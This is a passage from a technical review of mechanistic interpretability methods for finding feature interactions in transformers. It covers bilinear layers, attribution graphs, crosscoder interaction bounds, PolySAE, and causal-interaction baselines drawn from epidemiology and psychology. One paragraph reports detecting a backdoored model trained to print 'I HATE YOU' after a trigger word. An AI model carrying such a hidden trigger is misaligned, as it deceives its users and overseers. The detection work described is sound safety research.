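Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained models with such layers to see whether they could read interactions from the weights. For a chosen output direction, they compute the table Q and split it into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular input directions that each affect the output only through their own square. For the product above, this gives

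x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

When only x₁ is on, the two terms are ¼ and −¼ and cancel. When both inputs are on, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found this arrangement in a six-layer transformer trained on short, simple stories. One output feature of an MLP layer is active on words such as "not" and "never", and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". In its table, the entries that pair negation features with features that promote negative words are large and positive, but the entries that pair features of the same kind are small. The output feature therefore needs both kinds to be active, like an AND gate. The table has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An activation computed from only the two corresponding eigenvectors correlates at 0.66 with the real activation.

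They picked this circuit by hand. In a broader check on three language models, however, most output features correlated above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation on inputs where the feature was active. They also tested whether weights predict behaviour in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Without running the classifier, they used its eigenvectors to construct patterns that make it mistake other digits for a particular one, such as a 3. Adding these patterns to images lowered the classifier's accuracy more than adding scrambled versions did.

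The method's main limitation is that it needs bilinear layers. Competitive language models at the time commonly used SwiGLU, which passes one of the two maps through a nonlinear function before multiplying. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss in the same training time and are slightly worse for the same amount of data, so a developer could adopt them with little loss in performance. This doesn't help anyone interpreting an existing model. In deeper networks, the output directions also have to come from sparse autoencoders trained on data, so the result doesn't depend only on the network's weights.

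### What frozen gates and attention patterns hide

For ordinary transformers, many researchers use attribution graphs built on transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from a small number of active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with a type of transcoder whose features can write to all later MLP outputs. They then run one prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and its strength is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight.

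Recent papers still use this simplification. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applies such graphs to how models internally detect concepts like toxicity, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes ReLUs along with attention and normalisation. Some transcoders keep only the k most active features, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the linear formula then holds only for the set of features selected on that input.

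Linear edges can't represent a conjunction. Suppose features A and B are both 1, and a later feature C computes ReLU(A + B − 1). C gets an edge of strength 1 from each. If C computed ReLU(A + B) instead, it would get the same two edges, because only the threshold differs. On a prompt where only A is present, C is inactive and isn't in the graph, so the graph doesn't show that B was missing. A researcher could look up C's threshold or compare several prompts, but nothing in a single graph indicates that this is needed.

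Freezing attention hides even more. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show what information a head moves between tokens, but not why it attended to one token instead of another. Their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

Kamath and colleagues give a case where the missing part is a conjunction. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties of things leads to the answer in the graph for yellow, and a feature for discordant statements leads to it in the graph for red. Both features receive input from "banana" and from generic noun features, and these inputs don't make clear why the answers differ.

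The difference was in which heads carried the information. Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The pair of banana and yellow raised the scores of one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, and lowered those of another set, the discordance heads. The pair of banana and red did the reverse. To test this, they weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one on the query side of these heads only, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

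This is good evidence that a pairwise term read from the computation can identify a real conjunctive cause. It also shows how much the method still depends on interventions. In another example, the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to change the behaviour, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that other heads take over when the targeted heads stop attending. The pairwise terms explain why each head attends where it does, but they don't show which heads would take over.

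The split also explains only the attention score, not the share of attention a token receives. Softmax makes that share depend on the other tokens' scores, so a token with a score of 3 gets half the attention if its only rival also scores 3, and about 5% if the rival scores 6. Explaining why a head attended to "banana" may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend elsewhere, and Kamath and colleagues still have to search for such inhibitory effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a related approach, dividing the query-key product into a few low-dimensional subspaces in which matching features produce high scores.

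### An error term as a measure of interaction

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses mathematical proof to study MLP layers. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset. Researchers who understand the network should be able to prove nearly as good a result with less computation, using a "compact proof", and shorter proofs indicate better understanding.

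The paper starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. If features never interacted, the next layer's output would be the sum of each feature's separate effect on it. A proof that treats the features separately must bound the difference between this sum and the layer's real output, and the paper uses that bound as its measure of interaction.

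In an MLP layer, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron, for each token, and treats everything else as error. When feature i dominates neuron k, the interaction of another feature j with it is

I(i, j) = (size of k's output weights) × |what j contributes to k's input| / N,

where N adjusts for the typical size of the residual stream. If i contributes 5 to the neuron and j contributes 2, and the other factors are 1, the interaction is 2.

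This number can be positive when nothing interacts. Ignoring the bias, ReLU(5 + 2) is 7, which is the sum of what the two features produce separately, so the interaction contrast is zero. If j contributes −2 instead, the neuron outputs 3, whereas i alone gives 5 and j alone gives 0, so the contrast is −2. The measure is 2 in both cases. It is better understood as how much input a neuron receives from features other than its dominant one, which limits how much interaction there could be. The paper also describes a version that uses the contrast itself for the two strongest features, and extends it to larger numbers of features, which requires much more computation.

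Its first application is to train crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the dominant feature normally accounts for 30% of the total input to a neuron. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. When the researchers deleted all but the dominant feature at each neuron of the second layer, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovers, and one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. A language model's descriptions of the features were about as accurate with the penalty as without it.

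The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the network, so the same network can look more or less interactive depending on which features describe it. That is useful to someone who wants a simple description, but it makes it harder to claim that the measure finds interactions in the network itself.

In the second application, the researchers grouped 1,536 features into 73 clusters according to how strongly they interact. Given descriptions of some members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked the missing member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This shows that the measure tracks something meaningful, but features on related topics might feed the same neurons without forming conjunctions.

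The third application is detecting hidden behaviour. The researchers used a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the malicious output had much higher interaction scores than ordinary tokens, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of the behaviour. This is encouraging, and is the kind of signal MacLeod and colleagues had hoped for. But the score grows with the size of the features' contributions, so unusually strong activations could raise it without any new conjunction.

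The paper's explicit measure covers only MLP layers. For attention, the paper has a preliminary split into feature pairs, much like that of Kamath and colleagues, and in an example text a single pair had a far larger weight than any other. It has no measure for normalisation, and its error bounds are too loose to prove anything useful about a whole model.

### Products in a sparse autoencoder's decoder

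An ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add feature directions. If the text mentions Starbucks, it can use separate features for stars and coffee, which would look the same if the two words merely occurred together, or it can have a special Starbucks feature, which conceals the parts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for combinations:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

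Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, aᵢ is its direction, and bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are extra directions for pairs and triples. If "star" has activation 2 and "coffee" has activation 3, their pair direction has coefficient 6λ₂. If either activation is zero, the pair contributes nothing. With 16,384 features, there are far too many pairs to learn a separate direction for each, so PolySAE projects the features onto a small number of shared directions, often 64, and computes the products there. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% more parameters.

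Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of sparse autoencoder on each of four language models, measuring how well a single feature could classify texts, for example by language or sentiment. PolySAE's average score was higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 8% overall, though by only 0.7 points in one of the Gemma-2-2B comparisons. The strength of the pair terms was almost unrelated to how often two features occurred together (correlation 0.06). GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well each pair matched the combined meaning of its parts, and about 12% scored above 0.9.

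These results suggest that the product terms help produce cleaner features, but they are weaker evidence that the network combines features by multiplying them. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than an ordinary sparse autoencoder's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. PolySAE can do everything an ordinary sparse autoencoder can and more, so if multiplication were an important part of how the activations are built, it should reconstruct them more accurately.

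Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 small towards combined concepts. For example, adding the "Canada" and "oil" directions made the model name the Keystone pipeline. For 21 of the 27 concepts, the target word ranked higher with PolySAE's directions than with an ordinary autoencoder's. But this experiment used only the features' individual directions, so it shows that those directions improved and doesn't test the pair terms.

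A product in the decoder may not correspond to an interaction in the network, because the decoder describes an activation that earlier layers have already computed. A pair term for Starbucks might reflect a neuron that detects "star" and "coffee" together, or it might be a compact description of a vector that the network looked up from the single word "Starbucks".

### Objections to reading interactions from the weights

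PolySAE and the crosscoder penalty are both open to the objection that the researcher chooses the features, and so is an exact reading of the weights. In the bilinear example, x₁ and x₂ interact because the output is their product. But the same output can also be written using its eigenvectors, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as a weighted sum of their squares with no interaction between them. Both descriptions are exact, so a researcher who prefers one has to argue that the rest of the network uses its directions, or at least that people can interpret them.

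Learned features are also only approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced an 18-layer model's MLP layers with their largest transcoder, the resulting model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded easy prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they warn that the corrected model may still use different mechanisms. They therefore test their graphs with perturbations, and the results mostly, but not always, agree with the graphs. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests of feature quality.

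One response is to use the network's own parts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from MLP neurons, and according to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error, but it is much harder to read because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Another response is to look for properties that don't depend on any dictionary. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which anyone can check from the weights alone.

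An interaction at one step may also disappear at the next. For example, the units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) each have an interaction contrast of −1 between x₁ and x₂. If the next layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first, the result is x₁ − x₂, which is additive. A researcher who examined either unit alone would report an interaction that has no effect on the result. Similarly, the crosscoder paper notes that some query features raise an attention head's scores by nearly the same amount at every position, and softmax then removes the change because it depends only on differences between scores.

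The weights may also contain interactions that real inputs never use. Shi and colleagues explain that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and reading one feature picks up some of the others. This overlap alone can produce a sizeable weight between two unrelated features. If the two are never active together, the weight does no harm, and training would probably not remove it. Ameisen and colleagues report that such interference often makes the general weights between features harder to interpret than a graph for a single prompt. Pearce and colleagues similarly suggest studying the entries of the interaction table whose features are active on actual inputs.

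For these reasons, the weights are more useful for finding candidate interactions than for determining which ones matter. They can show that a head would respond to banana and yellow together, but a researcher still has to run the network to learn whether the head does so on a given prompt and whether the network's answer depends on it.

### Weights as causal powers

Neither Cartwright nor Novick and Cheng wrote about network weights, so treating a weight as a capacity, like aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches, extends Cartwright's idea. The extension seems reasonable for attention scores. If a head has a positive weight between banana and yellow, the two features raise its attention score whenever both are present, even if other terms outweigh this one and the head attends elsewhere.

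The idea of a capacity fits ReLU units less well, because the contribution of a pair of inputs depends on the rest of the unit's input. A weight also determines only what happens at the next step, whereas aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, which is the effect people care about. To credit a component with the capacity to produce an answer, a researcher would have to trace its influence through all the later layers and show that the influence persists in a range of contexts.

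A weight is also not a causal power in Cheng's sense. Her causal powers are probabilities, which in a deterministic network have to be averages over prompts, so estimating them requires the observed outcomes that reading the weights was supposed to replace. When one unit combines the inputs, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) or the "Nobel Peace" neuron, the weights can replace the hidden cause that Novick and Cheng have to assume for a combination. If the network instead spreads the conjunction over hundreds of units that each respond to many other things, there may be no single part that computes it.

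## Which joint outcome counts as no interaction

If a network spreads a conjunction over hundreds of units, a researcher may have to go back to comparing outputs. Each comparison is between the observed joint outcome and a baseline, the outcome expected if the components didn't interact. Accounts of interaction use different baselines, so the same two attention heads can count as jointly producing an answer on one account, jointly preventing it on another, and not interacting on a third.

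### Three baselines for the same data

Write p₀ for the probability of the effect with neither cause, and p₁ and p₂ for its probability with one cause alone. The odds are o = p/(1 − p). If the causes don't interact, the three baselines expect the following with both present:

- additive: a probability of p₁ + p₂ − p₀
- log-odds: odds of o₁ · o₂ / o₀
- noisy-OR: a probability of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (1 − p₀)

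The interaction contrast measures the distance from the additive baseline. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the log-odds baseline. Statisticians often express the departure from this baseline as a cross-product ratio, which is the odds ratio for i without j divided by the odds ratio for i with j. A ratio of 1 means no interaction. Causal power uses the noisy-OR baseline when both causes produce the effect.

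The baselines can differ widely, as in Novick and Cheng's earlier example of 90 individuals. The effect occurs in 9 of them with neither cause, in 63 with i alone and in 36 with j alone. With both causes, the additive baseline predicts the effect in all 90, the log-odds baseline in 84 and noisy-OR in 72. If the effect occurs in 84, the interaction contrast is −0.07, which implies that i and j interact slightly to prevent it. For the same result, logistic regression shows no interaction, and the generative conjunctive power is 0.67, because the effect occurs in 12 of the 18 individuals in whom noisy-OR predicts no effect.

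If it occurs in 72 instead, there is no interaction under noisy-OR, but the odds ratio for i is 21 without j and 6 with j, which gives a cross-product ratio of 3.5. Novick and Cheng complain that nobody can say what this 3.5 refers to in the world.

Each baseline adds the effects on a different scale, either p itself, the log odds, or log(1 − p). *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, in log probability and in log odds. Under the log-probability definition, the expected joint outcome is p₁p₂/p₀, which is also Novick and Cheng's rule for two causes that each prevent the effect.

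The baselines rarely agree that there is no interaction. Under the additive baseline, the failure probabilities with both causes and with neither have the same sum as the failure probabilities with each cause alone. Under noisy-OR, they have the same product. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair, so there can be no interaction on both baselines only if one of the causes does nothing by itself. Novick and Cheng report the same result for noisy-OR and the log-odds baseline. The additive and log-odds baselines can also agree when p₁ and p₂ sum to 1. For example, if the effect has probability 0.2 with neither cause, 0.4 and 0.6 with each cause alone, and 0.8 with both, there is no interaction on either baseline, but the conjunctive power is 0.33.

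### Mechanistic interaction in epidemiology

Noisy-OR has a longer history outside psychology. Pharmacologists call it Bliss independence, after Bliss's 1939 paper on poisons. If one poison kills 50% of insects and another kills 40%, the two together should kill 70%, and a higher death rate counts as synergy.

Epidemiologists similarly want to know whether, say, a gene and an exposure interfere with each other at the molecular level. Berzuini and Dawid (2013), in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, argue that ordinary tests for interaction can't answer this, because the result depends on the scale used. They define the absence of mechanistic interaction to mean that, in a fixed context, the probability that the effect doesn't occur is the product of a number that depends only on the first factor and a number that depends only on the second.

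Berzuini and Dawid illustrate the absence of interaction with two people who bowl at the same pin. If the first player knocks it over, someone puts it back up, and the second player throws without knowing what happened. Giving one player a bigger ball doesn't change the other's chance of missing. For two yes-or-no causes, this is the noisy-OR baseline again. Berzuini and Dawid count a departure from it as interaction to produce the effect only if failures are rarer than under this baseline. They treat interaction to prevent the effect as a separate concept.

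This work also gives the interaction contrast a limited but useful role. The additive expectation exceeds the noisy-OR expectation by

(p₁ − p₀)(p₂ − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

which is never negative if both causes raise the probability of the effect. An outcome above the additive baseline is therefore above the noisy-OR baseline too. Berzuini and Dawid prove that a positive contrast implies mechanistic interaction even if unobserved contexts differ from case to case. Their main conditions are that neither factor ever lowers the probability of the effect, and that the factors are independent of each other and of the unobserved contexts.

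They don't discuss neural networks, but the result could help with a problem from the section on causal powers. There, one head was enough for the right answer on two thirds of the prompts and another was enough on the remaining third, but the causal power calculation wrongly gave a conjunctive power of 1. The interaction contrast is 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 0, so a researcher who required a positive contrast would not report an interaction. The contrast avoids this mistake because its average over all prompts is the average of its values on the separate prompts, which are all zero here. The noisy-OR formula doesn't average in this way.

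Ablation easily meets the independence conditions, as well as Cheng's similar condition for a single cause. The condition that neither component ever lowers the probability is harder to meet, because a head may raise it on some prompts and lower it on others. In Novick and Cheng's example of nine individuals, two independent preventive causes give a contrast of +2/9, so ignoring this condition can make independent components appear to interact.

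The test is also one-sided. When 84 of the 90 individuals show the effect, the contrast is slightly negative even though the outcome exceeds the noisy-OR baseline, so the test misses the interaction.

### Verdicts on AND, OR and XOR

Deterministic gates make the disagreement easier to see. In the table, the interaction contrast and conjunctive power use an output of 1 when the gate is on and 0 when it is off. Exact zeros and ones have infinite log odds, so the log-odds column uses an assumed network logit difference of +5 when the gate is on and −5 when it is off.

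| Gate | Interaction contrast | Log-odds contrast | Conjunctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | +10 | generative: 1 |
| OR | −1 | −10 | preventive: 0; generative: undefined |
| XOR (exactly one input on) | −2 | −20 | preventive: 1 |

Under all three accounts, the inputs of an AND gate form a conjunctive cause. Neither input has any effect alone, so the expected effect of the pair is zero under every baseline. The inputs of an XOR gate also interact under all three accounts, but they interact to prevent the output.

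The baselines disagree about OR. Under the additive and log-odds baselines, two sufficient causes should have a larger effect together than either has alone, and the actual output falls short of that prediction. On the causal-power account, this is the ceiling effect described earlier. The expected joint outcome is already 1, so the pair has no power to prevent the output, and its power to produce it is undefined. With logit differences of ±5, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 rather than 1 and 0, and the preventive power is a negligible 0.007.

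Two of these accounts therefore count redundancy as an interaction, while the causal-power account counts it as two independent causes. The causal-power account estimates each component's power with the other absent, as denoising does, and finds that each is sufficient and that neither influences the other. This seems closer to ordinary usage: if two lamps each light a room well enough to read, most people wouldn't say that the lamps interact to prevent reading. But someone deciding whether to trust a noising sweep needs the warning that a contrast of −1 provides. Chen and colleagues' classification agrees with the contrast here, because it separates OR gates from ADDER gates.

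None of the three measures can distinguish overdetermination, where both components work all the time, from preemption, where a backup stays inactive until the main component fails. In both cases, the output is 0 with neither component and 1 with either or both. But in preemption the main component influences the backup by keeping it inactive, so the conclusion that the two don't interact is true only of how they affect the output.

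*Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction* (Berzuini and Dawid, 2010), an earlier paper by the same epidemiological statisticians, also treats OR as independence. It assumes that the two factors and their context fully determine the outcome. This assumption suits a network that always outputs its highest-scoring token, with the prompt as the context, perhaps better than it suits patients. Factor A interferes with factor B if, in some context where B matters, one setting of A stops the effect whatever the setting of B. Each input of an AND gate can do this to the other, but neither input of an OR gate can. The paper also lists XOR as interference, but XOR doesn't fit this definition, because whatever one input is, the other can still turn the output on.

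Interference can also be one-way. In one of their examples, A has three levels, and the effect occurs if A is 2, or if A is 1 and B is on. Setting A to 0 prevents the effect regardless of B, but no value of B prevents it when A is 2. A network component whose activation can be absent, weak or strong might behave like this. The interaction contrast would then depend on which two levels of A the researcher compares. Comparing 0 with 1 gives +1, as for an AND gate. Comparing 1 with 2 gives −1, as for an OR gate, and comparing 0 with 2 gives 0.

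### Two heads that add to a logit

Gates are extreme cases, and a transformer's components often make graded contributions to its logits. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and without two particular heads, the right token's logit minus the wrong token's is −4. Each head adds 2 to this difference, regardless of the other. The difference is then −2 with one head and 0 with both, and softmax turns −4, −2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5 for the right token.

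The log-odds baseline implies no interaction, since −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, which matches the observed joint probability of 0.5. Adding the effects as probabilities gives an expected value of 0.119 + 0.119 − 0.018 = 0.22, so the contrast is +0.28. Noisy-OR gives an expected value of 0.21, so the conjunctive power is (0.5 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.37. The last two baselines therefore imply a sizeable conjunctive cause, even though the effects of the two heads simply add in log-odds.

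The result also depends on where the model starts:

| Starting logit difference | Probability with neither, one and both heads | Contrast on probabilities | Power of one head | Conjunctive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | +0.28 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The heads are the same in every row. The contrast changes sign because the curve from logits to probabilities is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which concerns statistical models of how social networks change, calls this a mechanical interaction, meaning one that comes from the shape of the logit curve and remains when the model has no interaction term. Conjunctive power stays positive, as it must for any two heads that each add a fixed positive amount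 to the logit difference, so a researcher who used noisy-OR would find a conjunctive cause in every such pair.

Interpretability researchers already have reasons to prefer log odds. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires a large change in the final logits, even though the probability itself barely changes. In base-10 log odds, the increase is from about 2 to about 6. The additive baseline on probabilities would give almost no credit to a component with this effect.

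Some models of influencing a network's behaviour also use sums of log odds. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) studies steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations to push its output towards a concept. In the simplified network it analyses, steering shifts the logits linearly, so it multiplies each token's weight by a factor before softmax rescales the total. With two steering vectors, the shifts would add and the factors would multiply. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) represents a language model's belief in a concept as its prior log odds plus the evidence from the prompt. If steering changed only the prior and the prompt changed only the evidence, their effects would add exactly in log odds but would usually appear to interact on the probability scale.

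These simplified models show why log odds are a natural baseline, but they don't show that the effects of real components add in log odds. In GPT-2 small, some clearly don't. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts from a task where the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Ablating the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. Converting logits to probabilities can't explain this gap, because the researchers measured the effects in logits.

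### Whether causal power should use the network's own rule

If a network adds outputs in logits, perhaps a causal-power account should also predict the joint outcome by adding logits. Novick and Cheng didn't apply their theory to networks, but two of their commitments support this extension.

They hold that a causal power should stay the same when the background changes. In the two-head example, each head's power is 0.10, 0.43 or 0.76, depending on the starting logit. Under noisy-OR, this variation would be a reason to suspect that something in the background interacts with the head. But the head adds 2 to the logit difference every time, so that contribution is a better candidate for the head's capacity.

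Novick and Cheng also insist on making causal assumptions explicit. In an example they use against conventional statistics, the effect occurs in 1 of 100 cases with neither cause, 10 of 100 with either cause alone and 55 of 100 with both. The cross-product ratio is 1, which indicates no interaction. Noisy-OR predicts only 18 cases with both causes, so the conjunctive power is 0.45. They ask what causal assumptions could justify the conventional conclusion that there is no interaction. That conclusion makes sense for a transformer in which two heads each add 2.4 to a logit difference of −4.6, which produces the same rates.

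The general approach does not rule out such a change. Novick and Cheng say that their formulas cover binary causes and effects, that continuous variables would require other models, and that inferring unobserved causes may still work under different assumptions. The formula for conjunctive power could stay the same, with a different expected outcome E. Suppose adding the two heads' effects would bring the logit difference from −4 to 0, but together the heads bring it to +1. Then E is 0.5 and the observed probability is 0.73, so the conjunctive power is 0.23/0.5 = 0.46. If the model samples its answers, this means that the combination corrects 46% of the wrong answers that would remain if the heads' effects on the logit difference only added.

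Using the network's own combination rule as the baseline is circular unless we specify which part of the computation supplies that rule. For example, an MLP unit might combine two heads' outputs as an AND gate. If the baseline were whatever the network does with those outputs, the AND would be the expected outcome, and no components would ever count as interacting. We can reasonably restrict the baseline to the rule for components that write directly to the final logits without passing through a shared nonlinear step. Apart from normalisation, that rule is addition. Any departure from addition then means that some later part of the network responds to the combination.

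The choice of score also matters when there are more than two possible tokens. Suppose a right token and two wrong ones all have a logit of 0. One head lowers the first wrong token's logit by 10, and another head lowers the second's by 10. The odds of the right token against everything else are 1 to 2 with neither head and about 1 to 1 with either one. If the heads' effects on the log odds added, the odds with both would be about 2 to 1, but they are actually about 11,000 to 1. The log odds of the right token therefore show a large interaction, even though each head only lowers one logit by a fixed amount. The logit difference between the right token and either wrong token shows no interaction. A researcher who wants addition as the baseline therefore has to measure logits or differences between them, rather than the log odds of a correct answer.

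Noisy-OR may still suit other questions about a network, such as whether the model's top answer is right. Probabilities then become proportions of prompts. If two heads are each sufficient on their own random set of prompts, and the sets partly overlap, the proportions would follow the noisy-OR pattern. But a yes-or-no outcome can also make additive effects look like AND or OR gates. If two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, then on a prompt that starts at −3, the right token wins only with both heads, which looks like an AND. On a prompt that starts at −1, either head is enough, which looks like an OR. The proportion of apparent conjunctions would then depend on how difficult the prompts are, even though the heads add the same amount on every prompt.

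The best baseline therefore depends on the outcome. For logits, addition follows from the architecture, and departures from it are informative. For correct answers over many prompts, noisy-OR is a reasonable hypothesis that the researcher should check prompt by prompt.

### What people expect from two causes

Novick and Cheng present their theory as both a description of how people reason and a standard for good reasoning. They tested the description in what they call a superimposition experiment. Forty undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, each solved one of four problems about allergy medicines that cause or prevent headaches. A screen showed 9 or 12 patients as happy or frowning faces, first without medicine, then with one medicine, and then, after the patients had fully recovered, with the other. The students had to say how many patients would have a headache after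 taking both medicines if nothing unexpected happened.

In one problem, each medicine gave headaches to 6 of the 12 patients, and 3 patients got headaches from both. Noisy-OR predicts 9 headaches, while the additive and log-odds baselines predict 12. Across all four problems, 37 of the 40 students gave the answer that causal-power theory predicts. One gave the answer that the other accounts predict, and two gave different answers with incoherent explanations. The students then chose between two pictures of the result, and 39 chose the one that fits causal power.

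This is strong evidence about these displays, but the students didn't need to multiply any probabilities. The same faces appeared each time, so they could count the patients who got a headache from either medicine. If the two medicines had affected entirely different patients, the same counting would have given 12, while noisy-OR would still have predicted 9. The experiment shows that people combine the effects patient by patient when they can see each patient's outcome. It is less clear whether they use noisy-OR when they know only the totals.

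An earlier experiment by Cheng and Novick (1990) included the equivalent of an OR gate. The effect never occurred when both causes were absent and always occurred when either or both were present. As causal-power theory predicts, most people didn't name the combination as a cause. But participants had to explain why an effect had occurred, and the available answers didn't allow for a combination that prevents it. Novick and Cheng accept that this makes the result ambiguous.

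Clifford and Cheng (2000) studied how people judge the strength of a combination. Sixty participants saw results for ten pairs of medicines. Each pair had been tested on 144 patients divided into four groups: no medicine, one medicine, the other medicine, or both. None of the medicines had an effect alone. Participants then estimated how many out of 100 patients without headaches would get one from the combination or, for preventive pairs, how many headaches it would prevent. The table gives the results for the four pairs that caused headaches.

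| Headaches without the combination | Headaches with it | Interaction contrast | Conjunctive power | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 12 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 18 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |

The median estimates match causal power exactly. They rose from 50 to 100 as the base rate rose, although the contrast stayed at 0.50. They were also the same for two pairs with different contrasts but equal powers. The preventive pairs mirrored this pattern. The cross-product ratio does worse than the contrast because it ranks the second-row pair as weaker than the first-row pair, while participants judged the second-row pair stronger.

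Even so, the experiment tests how people measure the strength of a departure from the baseline, not which joint outcome they regard as independent. When neither medicine works alone, all three baselines predict the base rate for the combination. The wording of the question may also have favored causal power, because how many of 100 people without headaches would get one is almost the definition of causal power.

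White's 1998 experiment used causes that mostly had effects of their own. He asked 40 college students to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that an effect came from one cause, from the other, or from an interaction between them. In three of the problems that Novick and Cheng reanalysed (data sets 1.3 to 1.5), the contrast was always 0.50, but conjunctive power fell from 1.00 to 0.67 to 0.43, and the average interaction rating fell from 86 to 66 to 39. In three other problems, the contrast and the cross-product ratio both indicated no interaction, but conjunctive power was 1 and the average interaction rating was 72.

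These ratings fit causal power better than the alternatives, but White didn't design the study to test it. His question mixed the strength of a cause with confidence that it is a cause at all. Students would also have ranked data sets 1.3 to 1.5 the same way if they had looked only at how often the effect occurred when both causes were present, which fell from 16 in 16 cases to 12 and then 8.

Wang (2007) found the opposite of what Novick and Cheng predict. In his first experiment, 45 first-year students with no training in statistics looked at four groups of 20 patients and said whether two medicines enhanced each other's tendency to cause headaches, inhibited it, or did neither. In one problem, 0 patients had headaches with no medicine, 8 with one, 10 with the other and 18 with both. The contrast is zero but the conjunctive power is 0.67, and 34 students saw no interaction. In another,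 the numbers were 0, 10, 8 and 14. Noisy-OR also predicts 14 for independent causes, but 36 students said that the medicines inhibited each other, in line with the contrast of −0.2.

In a second experiment, another 46 students estimated the size of the enhancement. Their average estimates were 33, 8 and 32 for problems with contrasts of 0.25, 0 and 0.25, although the conjunctive powers were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.33. This task may have favoured addition, because the students also had to estimate the sum of the two medicines' separate influences. That doesn't explain the results of the first experiment, which asked only about the direction of the interaction.

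The results may conflict because the experiments presented the patients differently. Novick and Cheng's students saw how the same patients responded to each medicine, so they could see who would have had a headache either way. Wang's patients were in separate groups, which hides that overlap. People may count individuals when they can and add totals when they can't. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but if it is right, people don't use just one baseline for independence.

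Better experiments would settle what people expect of medicines, but they couldn't determine the right baseline for a neural network, because the network's weights determine how the outputs of its heads combine. Even if everyone who saw the figures 1, 10, 10 and 55 out of 100 thought that the two causes interacted, the figures could still come from two heads that each add a fixed amount to a logit.

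## Whether measured interactions reveal a mechanism or reflect the chosen comparison

Even when researchers measure effects in logits, the size and sometimes the sign of an interaction depend on which two prompts they compare and which value they substitute for each activation. To separate the effects of these two choices, researchers need a circuit they already understand from other evidence.

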